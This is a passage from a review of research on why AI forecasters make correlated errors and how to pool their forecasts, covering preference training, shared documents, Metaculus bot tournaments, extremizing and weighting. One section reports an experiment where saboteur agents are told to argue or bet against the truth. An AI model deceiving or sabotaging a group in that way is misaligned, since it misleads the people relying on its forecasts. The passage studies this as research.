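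Assuming that independent models pick wrong answers at random also underestimates how often they agree when both are wrong. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that get it wrong choose one of them 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Two unrelated models would then agree 66% of the time when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and that their measure ignores this. The measure is also useless for yes/no events, because two forecasters who are both wrong must have given the same answer.

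Numerical estimates avoid this last problem, since there are many ways to be wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) for rough estimates of 529 fixed quantities, and measured errors in orders of magnitude. The errors had a correlation of 0.59 between single answers from different models, and 0.91 between two answers from the same model. On any given question, though, repeated answers from the same model behaved like independent draws from a distribution centred on the wrong number, so averaging them would only locate that wrong number more precisely.

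### Shared training text

Different companies train their models on overlapping collections of text, so their models may absorb the same facts and misconceptions. Spiro found a hint of this by sorting questions into five topics and comparing how much the models and the Metaculus community overstated the probability of "yes" in each. Before ChatGPT's launch, the two sets of overstatements had a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, the models overstated the probability by 0.249 and the community by 0.250. The models can't have caused the community's earlier errors, so Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from human writing. But the correlation rests on five points and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). After the launch it fell to −0.28, a change that could easily be due to chance.

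Studies disagree on whether models from the same family make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same developer, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Fortuna and Bertalanič couldn't detect any extra similarity within families.

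Fortuna and Bertalanič found that all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This tendency accounted for only 17% of the typical model's question-level error, and the models still erred on the same questions after it was removed. They caution that such correlations don't identify a cause. Similar training text could produce them, but so could awkward questions or mistakes in the answer key. Their audit flagged possible mistakes in 5.5% of the key's answers, and removing those questions changed the models' shared error very little.

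No experiment in this group changes only the training text. Shared text is a plausible explanation for much of the similarity between companies' models, but how much it explains is unknown.

### Preference training

After training a model on a large body of text, developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then on preferences between answers. A common method for the last step, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* that fine-tuning on preferences is the main reason copies of a model make the same errors.

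Their main experiments used ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests for common misconceptions. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. The copies traded on the answer through a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that always quotes a price. They took turns for three rounds, could see the current price, and carried their winnings or losses over to later questions.

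In this study, an error is a wrong answer. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70 across questions, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Copies answering alone had nearly the same correlation, which shows that the similarity did not come from watching the market price. Their correlation averaged 0.68 across four model families, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The errors of models from different families had a correlation of 0.40.

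Adding copies did not improve accuracy. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right on 67.6%, 68.0%, 66.0% and 69.6% of questions, while a single copy was right on 70.2%. Begin and colleagues say that the ten-copy market did worse than a single copy, but the gap is well within the margin of error, and another run of the all-honest market reached 70.4%.

To isolate the effect of preference training, the researchers compared the same models before and after DPO. They used models from the Allen Institute for AI (Tulu 3) and from a group at Princeton.

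| Model | Error correlation before DPO | After DPO | Accuracy before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The correlation rose sharply in all three comparisons. The Princeton result is the least convincing because its starting model was barely more accurate than a coin toss, and random guessing keeps correlations low, whereas the Tulu models started with reasonable accuracy. Further training that rewarded the smaller Tulu model for answers a program could check raised its correlation by only another 0.03, which is within the margin of error. Llama already had a correlation of 0.36 before any fine-tuning, so preference training adds to an existing similarity.

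This is good evidence that preference training makes a model's copies more alike, but the paper's talk of "monoculture" goes further than the evidence. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer in 90% of runs on three questions out of ten, and in 10% of runs on the other seven. Its copies are right 66% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.60. If training then makes the model always wrong on the first three questions and always right on the rest, the correlation rises to 1 and each copy's accuracy rises to 70%. A majority vote of many copies is right 70% of the time both before and after the training, so the training has made each copy more consistent without making the crowd less accurate.

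The before-and-after comparisons also cover only copies of one model, so they don't show that preference training makes different companies' models more alike. The closest evidence is from Goel and colleagues, who found a stronger link between accuracy and similar mistakes among instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests. But that training usually involves more than preference optimization, and the models differ in other ways too.

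Begin and colleagues also tried to make the copies less alike by changing the temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing words. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy from 71.2% to 69.3%. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 61.9%, so most of the added variety was error. Giving the ten copies different temperatures lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.45 and the market's accuracy from 70.4% to 66.0%.

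Assigning the copies different roles, such as sceptic, Bayesian or domain expert, worked better. The correlation between the copies was 0.44 and the market was right 73.2% of the time, though the gain in accuracy is too small to distinguish from chance. Mixing Llama with another model, Qwen2.5, gave the lowest correlation of the three strategies, 0.40, which raises the effective number of independent forecasters in a group of ten to about 2.2.

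The same study compared the market with a debate in which the agents read one another's arguments before answering again. Some agents were saboteurs, with instructions to work out the truth and then bet or argue against it. The debate was more accurate than the market with one saboteur among ten agents (74.0% to 67.6%) and with five (67.3% to 59.2%). With nine, the debate's accuracy fell to 44.0%, while the market's was 59.6%. A persuasive false argument can change other agents' minds in a debate, whereas a saboteur in the market has to pay more and more to keep moving the price.

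With eight saboteurs, the market's accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% when the researchers programmed the saboteurs to skip any trade once the correct answer's price exceeded 0.65. The rule removed nearly half of the hostile trades, so the improvement is little evidence of how real manipulators would behave.

All of these results come from models that are small by current standards, and only the Tulu comparison included a model with as many as 70 billion parameters. TruthfulQA may also exaggerate the correlations, because it consists of questions chosen because people commonly repeat the same falsehood in answering them. None of the questions were about future events. The agents nearly always reported 90 to 100% confidence, so the study is weak evidence about forecasters that give carefully graded probabilities.

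### Shared documents

Forecasters that search the web may also make similar errors because they read the same articles. In a simple model, each document contributes its own independent error, and a forecaster's error is the average over the documents it reads. The correlation between two forecasters' errors is then the share of their reading they have in common. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, used this model to motivate an experiment with three copies of GPT-5.4-mini. They collected up to 20 documents for each of 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. In one version, every copy read all the documents. In the other, all three read the half that best matched the question and divided the rest among them, so about three quarters of each copy's reading was shared.

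After a round of discussion, the copies that had read everything scored 0.1815 and those with split documents scored 0.1647. The copies that had read everything did worse than a constant forecast of 23%, the proportion of questions that resolved "yes", which would have scored 0.1782. Before the discussion, their forecasts were about as far from one another as those of the copies with split documents. During it, disagreement among the copies that had read everything fell by roughly three quarters, while the others stayed much further apart.

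The copies with identical reading had seen one another's probabilities as well as their arguments. When Li and colleagues hid the probabilities and let those copies exchange only arguments with cited documents, their score improved to 0.1649, almost exactly the score with split documents. On these questions, the harm apparently came from copies anchoring on one another's probabilities. On a second set of 231 questions, however, hiding the probabilities barely helped, and split documents still had a clear advantage (0.2212 against 0.2426).

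Shared documents therefore sometimes cause similarity, at least among copies of one small model working from a fixed set of search results. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers who test groups of AI forecasters report how much evidence the members share, as well as how different their models are. The Polymarket result is a reason to also report whether the members saw one another's probabilities.

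## Does it help to add more copies or more models?

Adding a different model to a pool usually improves the forecast if the new model is about as accurate as the existing ones. Adding another copy of a model already in the pool helps much less, and adding many weaker models can make the forecast worse. Most of the evidence comes from pools that use a plain average, a median or a majority vote.

### Twelve models against a human crowd

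*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 language models with the 925 people who took part in a Metaculus tournament between October 2023 and January 2024. Each model gave three forecasts on each of 31 yes/no questions, and the pooled forecast for each question was the median of all the answers. The pool had a Brier score of 0.20 and the median human forecast scored 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.85).

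Thirty-one questions are too few for a firm conclusion, though. The published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval that runs from a lead of about 0.07 for the models to a lead of about 0.09 for the people. Even the human crowd's lead of 0.06 over answering 50% to every question would not have been statistically significant. The researchers also tested whether the two crowds were equivalent and found that they were, but the test counted any gap smaller than 0.081 as equivalence.

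The pool did better than a typical member, as the 12 models' scores averaged about 0.23, but worse than GPT-4, which scored 0.15 alone. GPT-4 wasn't a safe choice beforehand, because in an earlier tournament it hadn't significantly beaten a constant forecast of 50%. The models also leaned towards "yes", with forecasts averaging 57% when only 45% of the events happened. Pooling can't remove a bias that most members share.

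In a second experiment, averaging GPT-4's forecast with the human crowd's median improved its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.13, and doing the same for Claude 2 improved its score from 0.22 to 0.14. Averaging worked slightly better than showing each model the human median and letting it revise its own forecast.

### More copies of one model

Copies are the cheapest members to add, but they reduced error only slightly in a study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, in which 15 models estimated fixed quantities. A team of 30 copies of the same model had a typical error only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's, and at best 5.4% smaller. If the copies' errors had been the same size but independent, and equally likely to be too high or too low, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%. With a correlation of 0.91 between two copies' errors, the effective-number formula likewise shows that 30 copies are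 equivalent to 1.1 independent forecasters.

More randomness didn't help much. Raising the temperature of four models from 0.4 to 1.0 made the copies' answers more than four times as spread out, but changed the error of a ten-copy team by only about 1%. Discussion didn't help much either. Five copies that read one another's answers and revised twice ended up with 93% less disagreement, but they used 15 times the computing of one copy answering once and had only 2.1% less error. Copies that revised without seeing anyone else's answers improved about as much.

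One model did gain a lot from repetition. On 15 questions about how many objects were in a container, using 30 copies of gpt-oss-20b cut the error by 22%. Answers to these questions varied more from run to run, relative to the error the copies shared, and averaging can remove only that variation.

Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, directly compared copies with different models. They asked three models to estimate the weights of 100 people and 100 small objects from photographs. They collected 75 answers per model for each picture, spread across five temperatures. The median of all 225 answers was not significantly better than the median of just three, one from each model at a temperature of zero, where a model's answers hardly vary.

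Across these tasks and a third one about product prices, the median of three answers beat 68% of individual guesses on average. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the median can never be the furthest of the three from the truth. A single model sometimes did better than the three combined, but no model was best on every task.

These experiments may understate how much it helps to run several copies of a research agent. Fortuna and Bertalanič's models answered briefly, without web search or extended reasoning. Two runs of an agent that searches the web can read different articles, so averaging their forecasts can combine more information. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that 86% of the winners in the autumn 2025 bot tournament combined several forecasts. Several entrants also said that cutting the number of runs per question to save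 money had backfired. But skilled developers do many other things that could explain their scores, so these survey results are only weak evidence that repetition itself helps.

### Five runs to spend

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, researchers at Mantic, a forecasting company in London, studied how to divide a fixed number of runs among several models. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions. Each model made three forecasts on each of 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus bot tournament. The researchers collected the evidence beforehand and wrote it into fixed prompts, so runs on the same question used the same evidence but differed in reasoning.

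They averaged the forecasts, kept the result between 5% and 95%, and scored it with a version of the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses:

100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to what happened)

A forecast of 50% earns 0 points, and a forecast that is certain and right earns 100.

The researchers had only three forecasts from each of the five models, so they scored all 101 possible ways to divide five runs among them. The best combination had two runs of the specially trained model, one each of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none of Kimi K2.5.

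The best team always used more than one model, as the paper stresses, but the limit of three runs required this. A second test gives better evidence because the researchers could mix three models at a time in any proportion, including 100% of one. In one trio, the best mix was 56% the specially trained model, 26% Gemini 3 Pro and 18% GPT-5. Mixing only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7.

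To see which models mattered most, the researchers removed each one in turn and looked for the best team without it. The best team scored about 1.7 points worse without Grok 4 and about 0.6 worse without the specially trained model, but less than 0.1 worse when either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro was removed. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that either could replace the other, so these results don't show that the team could do without both.

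The 1.7-point gain is small, like giving the actual outcome a probability of 70.8% instead of 70%. By comparison, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the extra training raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 38.6 to 45.8, more than four times the gain from adding Grok 4 to the team.

The paper gives no confidence intervals, but we can roughly estimate the margin of error. Suppose Grok 4's forecasts typically differ by 0.2 from those of the model that replaces it. Each member has a fifth of the weight, so the swap moves the pool's forecast by 0.04. If the pool assigns the actual outcome a probability of about 75%, the score changes by about 8 points on a typical question, sometimes up and sometimes down. Over 113 questions, the average change would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Grok 4's 1.7 points would barely exceed that margin, and the specially trained model's 0.6 would fall within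 it.

The researchers also used the same questions to choose the best team and to measure each member's value. No team without a given member can beat the best team, so these values can't be negative, and chance alone could make a useless member look valuable. The researchers treat the ranking of the members as robust and only the sizes of their values as uncertain. I'd want to see the ranking hold on a second set of questions before treating it as robust.

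Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* provide some independent support for using Grok. The developer of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source entry in the spring 2026 tournament, included Grok because its forecasts had a low correlation with those of the other models.

### How good must a newcomer be?

For a linear pool, we can work out exactly how much accuracy a newcomer may lack before it does harm. Suppose a pool of N equally weighted members has a Brier score of P, a newcomer has a score of F, and the average squared distance between the newcomer's forecasts and the pool's is D. After the newcomer joins with an equal weight, the pool's score is:

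(N × P + F) / (N + 1) − D × N / (N + 1)²

The first part is a weighted average of the two scores, and the second is the saving from their disagreement. The new score is better than P only if:

F − P < D × N / (N + 1)

With one existing member, this is the earlier rule that the gap in scores must be less than half the average squared distance. For a team of four with a Brier score of 0.14, a newcomer that scores 0.17 helps only if its forecasts typically differ from the pool's by more than 0.19. A newcomer that scores 0.20 helps only if its forecasts typically differ by more than 0.27.

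A forecaster can't meet this condition by differing from the pool at random, because random differences raise its Brier score by the full D, which is more than the condition allows. When it disagrees with the pool, it has to be closer to the truth often enough to make up for the times it is further away.

The rule helps explain why the Mantic team gained from diversity and some other crowds didn't. Mantic's five models had scores within a few points of one another, so a model's usefulness depended on how much it disagreed with the others. Fortuna and Bertalanič, whose models varied widely in accuracy, scored all 4,928 possible mixtures of two to five models. The typical mixture had an error 6.3% smaller than the average error of teams made of copies of each member. A mixture of the five models closest in accuracy gained 6.6% on the same measure, far more than copies gained, but it was not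 significantly better than a team of copies of its best member.

No mixture beat a team of copies of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. Among the five-model mixtures, a team's error had a correlation of 0.98 with its members' average error and only −0.10 with how similar their errors were. When models differ this much in accuracy, it makes sense to consider accuracy first when choosing a team.

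*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* shows the same trade-off. A majority vote of its 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best one, and it beat all but the top four. The paper concludes that majority voting doesn't help, but that is true only for someone who already knows which models are best.

The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Each question had four options, so 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore almost no evidence for the paper's claim that the group had far more knowledge than its vote showed.

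### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has compared teams of bots with teams of professional forecasters on live questions. In spring 2026, it ranked the bots on questions that the professionals hadn't answered, picked the top ten, and combined their forecasts on the 99 questions that both groups had answered. Choosing the team on one set of questions and scoring it on another avoids the selection problem in the Mantic experiment. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

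The score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
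| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is an estimate from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. By 2026 the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The change between spring and summer could also easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence on whether the bots are still catching up.

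People led the bots more clearly in individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot on the shared questions, and in summer four did. So the bots' near-tie as a team doesn't mean that each bot forecasts as well as a professional.

Metaculus also varied the size of the bot team. In spring, the top-ranked bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored about −2. The team of four did best, but the differences among these small teams, and their lead over the top bot, were well within the noise. Scores fell as teams grew larger, then levelled off at about 50 bots. In summer, Wilson found that teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten, and that all 274 bots together scored −12.08. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 80%, a score of −0.26 would correspond to 79.8% and a score of −12.08 to about 71%.

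The 264 extra forecasters could do this much damage if they share errors, because shared errors don't cancel when forecasts are averaged. Suppose the average of the top ten forecasts has a Brier score of 0.12, and each of the other 264 forecasts differs from it by a random amount, typically 0.2. If those differences are independent, adding all 264 bots raises the pool's Brier score by only about 0.0001. If the 264 bots instead all differ from the top ten by the same 0.15 on each question, in directions unrelated to the top ten's errors, the pool moves 0.145 towards them and its Brier score rises to 0.141.

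A large crowd of weak forecasters does serious harm only if they share a weakness. The spring bots could easily have shared one. Metaculus ran more than 60 of the 173, nearly all with the same prompt, and 11 of those used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools. Less reasoning was another likely weakness. In all eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, the version that reasoned less scored lower.

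This would also explain why the scores level off. In a team of 50, the 40 bots outside the top ten already have 80% of the weight in an average, so adding another hundred of them changes little. A median limits the effect of a few wild forecasts, but if most of the bots make the same mistake, the median will be wrong even when the top ten are right.

Even the small teams had less variety than their size suggests. Many bots already combine several forecasts. Metaculus's own bots forecast each question five times and submit a combined answer, so a team of ten may contain 50 or more runs. The top bots also relied on similar models. The ten highest-ranked independent developers who answered Metaculus's spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine used GPT-5.4.

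*AI forecasting in 2026* advises developers to combine three to seven varied runs from different model families. The tournament results are consistent with that range but too noisy to show which number is best. The advice is partly based on the Mantic experiment, so that experiment isn't independent support for it.

Picking the top ten bots by overall score may also leave out useful ones. A bot that is excellent on elections and poor on everything else would rank low, but it could improve the team's election forecasts. Metaculus suggests testing teams of strong bots with complementary skills instead of just taking the highest-ranked bots.

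## What rule should turn many forecasts into one?

Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, look for evidence and both end up at 70%. If they read the same article, the best combined forecast is 70%, because the second forecaster has no new evidence. If they found independent evidence, the combined forecast should be about 84.5%, because each one's evidence favours "yes" by odds of 7 to 3, and multiplying the odds by Bayes' rule gives 49 to 9. The operator sees 70% twice either way, so a rule that uses only those two numbers must be wrong in one of the two cases.

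*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* makes the same point with coins. Someone picks at random between a fair coin and a two-headed coin. A forecaster who sees the chosen coin land heads once should say there is a 2/3 chance that it has two heads. If two forecasters saw the same flip, their combined forecast should still be 2/3, but if they saw different flips that both landed heads, it should be 4/5.

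The table compares some common rules on the 70% example. We extremize a pool by multiplying its log-odds by a factor greater than 1. The extra loss in expected Brier score is the square of the forecast's distance from the right answer.

| Rule | Combined forecast | Extra loss if the evidence is the same | Extra loss if it is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, median or logarithmic pool | 70% | 0 | 0.021 |
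| Logarithmic pool, log-odds × 1.73 | 81.3% | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| Logarithmic pool, log-odds × 2 | 84.5% | 0.021 | 0 |

Forecasters who agree are more likely to share evidence. Suppose each forecaster's evidence is a clue that is right 70% of the time. Two forecasters with the same clue always agree, while two with independent clues agree 58% of the time. If we thought the two cases equally likely beforehand, seeing the forecasters agree raises the probability of a shared clue to 63%, and our best forecast for the outcome they both favor is about 75%.

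Not knowing how much information forecasters share does more damage to accuracy as their number grows. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) studies rules that average k forecasts and then multiply the average's distance from the starting point by a constant. It proves that no such rule can guarantee more than 4k/(k + 1)² of the possible improvement, even if the forecasters' signals can only be identical or fully independent. That limit is 89% for two forecasters but only 33% for ten. The right multiplier is 1 for ten identical signals and can be as high as 10 for ten independent ones, so the best compromise, about 1.8, works poorly in both cases.

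### When should a pool be more extreme?

There are two reasons to extremize. One is that the forecasters may have different evidence. If two forecasters have independent clues, and each clue is right 70% of the time, then each forecaster is well calibrated, since events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. But when both say 70%, the event happens 84.5% of the time, even though their average is still 70%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that each forecaster sensibly allows for what it doesn't know, but the crowd knows more than any of its members.

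The other reason is that each forecast may already be too close to 50%. *AIA Forecaster* argues that language models hedge, perhaps because of training on human feedback, and may give 60% when the true probability is 85%. If every copy of a model does this, the average is also too close to 50%.

Only the second reason applies to copies that have read the same documents. If ten well-calibrated copies all forecast 70%, they share the same evidence, so the event still happens 70% of the time and extremizing makes the forecast worse. If the copies hedge, extremizing helps, but it would help a single copy just as much. Checking a single copy's calibration can therefore show whether the pool needs correcting. Copies that run their own searches are an intermediate case.

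Averaging can also make the combined forecast too cautious. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, but random errors in reasoning lead one copy to forecast 72% and another 99.3%, which are equally far from 95% in log-odds. Their mean is only 86%, while the logarithmic pool gives 95%. Baron and colleagues note that the median also avoids this problem, but that all three methods are too cautious when forecasters have separate evidence.

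The AIA system gains a lot from extremizing. Its developers ran ten copies of OpenAI's o3, each with its own searches, on a set of ForecastBench questions. A single run had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the mean of ten scored 0.1140. The diversity identity implies that the runs typically differed from their mean by only about 6.5 percentage points. Extremizing the mean forecast by multiplying its log-odds by √3 (about 1.73) then improved the score to 0.1076, a larger gain than from averaging. Superforecasters scored 0.1110 on the same questions, so extremizing moved the system from slightly behind them to slightly ahead.

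Hedging is a plausible explanation for these figures, but separate evidence could also explain them, because the ten runs searched independently. One of the paper's examples of hedging is also debatable. In July 2024, o3 was asked whether a swimming world record would survive until 20 August. It estimated from the record's age that the chance of surviving any given week was more than 99%, then gave a final forecast of 97%. But the Paris Olympics fell within that period, and o3 correctly noted that swimmers tend to break records at major meets, so some of that caution was reasonable.

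The factor of √3 has less theory behind it than it seems. The developers took it from Neyman and Roughgarden, whose best factor approaches √3 as the crowd grows. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes, that result is about moving an average away from the forecasters' shared starting point, or prior, whereas the AIA system multiplies log-odds, which moves the forecast away from 50%. The developers did avoid tuning the factor to the test questions, which is an advantage because *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that the factor gives researchers an extra number to adjust. When they instead fitted the correction to a different benchmark, the score was 0.1104, and more than a third of the improvement disappeared.

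Some crowds' combined forecasts need to be moved toward 50% instead of extremized. Douven's 15 models, which had no web search, also answered 94 questions that resolved after all of their training had ended. Their mean scored 0.313 and their median 0.343, both worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The logarithmic pool, which gives near-certain forecasts more influence, did worse than the median. The mean was also no better than chance at ranking the events that happened above those that didn't. The models were far too confident given how little they knew, and extremizing their pooled forecasts would have made the scores worse.

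Multiplying the log-odds by a factor above 1 also moves the forecast away from 50%, which can be the wrong direction if the forecasters started from a different prior. Suppose two forecasters start at 90%, find independent evidence against the event and both fall to 70%. Bayes' rule then gives a combined forecast of about 38%, but multiplying the log-odds by √3 gives 81%. *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* (Peker and Wilkening, 2022) therefore proposes moving the average away from an estimate of the forecasters' prior.

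### Weights from past errors

An operator with a record of past forecasts can estimate which forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. In 1969, Bates and Granger proposed setting weights from the variances and covariances of the forecasters' errors, as *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) recounts. Suppose two unbiased forecasters have error variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, and the first has weight w. The pool's error variance is:

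w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂ + 2w(1 − w)c

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

The same method works for larger groups. Suppose three forecasters all have an error variance of 1. Two are near-copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, and the third has independent errors. If each near-copy has weight a, the third has weight 1 − 2a, and the pool's error variance is:

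2a² + 2 × 0.9a² + (1 − 2a)² = 7.8a² − 4a + 1

The variance is lowest when a is 4/15.6, or about 0.26, which leaves a weight of 0.49 for the independent forecaster. The variance is then 0.49, compared with 0.53 for equal weights. The near-copies together get only slightly more weight than the independent forecaster because their combined forecast is only slightly more accurate.

The best weight can even be negative. If two forecasters have error variances of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives weights of 1.35 and −0.35. The less accurate forecaster makes mostly the same errors, but larger, so subtracting some of its forecast cancels part of the shared error. The improvement is small, though, with an error variance of 0.96 instead of the 1 from using the more accurate forecaster alone.

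On yes/no questions, the luck of the outcome adds the same amount to every variance and covariance, so it cancels out of the formula, but it still makes the weights hard to estimate. Economists have repeatedly found that supposedly optimal weights do worse than equal ones, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) explains that Smith and Wallis (2009) attributed the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights. If the best weights are close to equal, those errors can reduce accuracy more than the better weights would improve it.

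We can estimate how many resolved questions an operator needs before estimated weights beat equal weights. For two forecasters, using the wrong weight adds D × (error in the weight)² to the pool's Brier score, where D is the average squared distance between their forecasts. If the operator estimates the weight by least squares from n past questions, the error adds about P/n on average, where P is the pool's Brier score. For a pool that scores 0.15, that is about 0.0015 after 100 questions. Suppose the best weight is 0.6 and the two forecasts typically differ by 0.2. Using 0.5 instead adds only 0.04 × 0.1² = 0.0004, so equal weights score better on average until the operator has about 375 resolved questions. With 15 forecasters, the operator has to estimate 14 weights, which adds about 0.02 after 100 questions.

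An operator often does better with a simple rule based on which forecasters share a model. In the example with two near-copies, we could average the near-copies first and then average the result with the third forecast. This gives weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and a variance within 0.001 of the minimum. The operator needs no past data, only the knowledge that two of the forecasters run on the same model. *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that equal weights are exactly optimal when all forecasters have the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation. Weighting copies of one model by their track records therefore mostly adds noise.

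Past performance can still help when there is enough of it. In large human forecasting tournaments, prediction market prices beat the simple mean of people's stated forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, found that teams' stated forecasts beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts and better forecasters and recalibrated the result. They made all three changes together, so the weights may not deserve most of the credit. (In a wagering mechanism, forecasters influence their own weights by choosing how much to stake.)

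Error correlation is also a poor guide to weights unless one accounts for accuracy. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, combined pairs of ten open-weight models by weighted vote on science questions and digital forensics tasks. The correlation between two models' correct answers explained at most 9% of the variation in how much the vote improved on the better model. Adjusting the correlation for the highest value possible at the models' accuracies raised this to 67% on the main set of science questions. The weaker model can overturn more of the better model's right answers than it can correct wrong ones, and the difference equals the gap in their accuracy.

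### Market prices and learned weights

The AIA developers estimated weights for combining their system with market prices. On 1,610 questions from an active prediction market, their system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better). The best weights were 0.33 for the system and 0.67 for the market, and the combination scored 0.106. So a forecaster that is clearly worse than the market can still improve the market's forecast when the two are combined. These figures imply that the two forecasts typically differed by about 0.21 and that equal weights would have scored about 0.1075, so most of the gain came from including both forecasts rather than from the exact weights.

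On ForecastBench's market questions, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097 (lower is better). The estimated weights were about 0.87 for the system and 0.14 for the market, but on questions not used to estimate the weights, the combination scored 0.079, worse than the system alone. The 95% confidence interval for the system's weight ran from 0.42 to 1.00, so the data barely determined the weights.

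Douven trained two more flexible methods to combine forecasts from 15 models. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted forecasts and converts the total into a probability, and the other was a small neural network. Both learned from 160 older questions and then forecast the 94 newer ones. The regression scored 0.241 and the network 0.264, compared with 0.313 for the mean forecast. Nine of the regression's 15 weights were negative. The size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with how independent its errors were and almost no correlation with its accuracy. Douven concludes that learned weights work by exploiting differences between the models' errors.

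The regression may have beaten the mean mainly by discounting confident forecasts. Always saying 50% would also have beaten the mean by 0.063, and the regression beat that constant by only 0.009. The regression was also closer to the truth than the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, which suggests that it avoided some large mistakes. Douven found a formula using just two models that scored 0.243, but its forecasts always fall between 27% and 73%, so its score has to be fairly close to 0.25. With only 15 models, the correlation of 0.48 is also below the usual threshold for significance.

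The study gives stronger evidence that a model's past scores can be a misleading basis for setting its weight, because some models' training data may have included the older outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of questions that resolved before its training cutoff and 44% of those that resolved after it. Across the original 208 questions, the mean forecast of the small models that Douven ran locally had a Brier score 35.8% higher (worse) than that of the larger commercial models. On the newer questions, the gap was 8.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, while Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. With only 94 newer questions, some of these changes in rank are due to chance, but an operator who set weights from the older scores would partly have been rewarding models for recalling outcomes instead of predicting them.

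### Asking forecasters to predict each other

When forecasters have no useful track record, an operator can ask them what they expect the others to say. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each person for a forecast and a guess at the average forecast of everyone else. Their simplest correction, the minimal pivot, subtracts the mean guess from the mean forecast and adds the difference to the mean forecast.

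This can solve the puzzle of the two forecasters at 70%. If they know they read the same article, each guesses that the other will say 70%, so the gap is zero and the combined forecast stays at 70%. If they know their clues are independent, each thinks the other's clue has a 58% chance of pointing to "yes". The other's forecast will be either 70% or 30%, so each expects it to be about 53% on average. The gap is then 17 points, and the minimal pivot gives 87%, close to the correct 84.5%.

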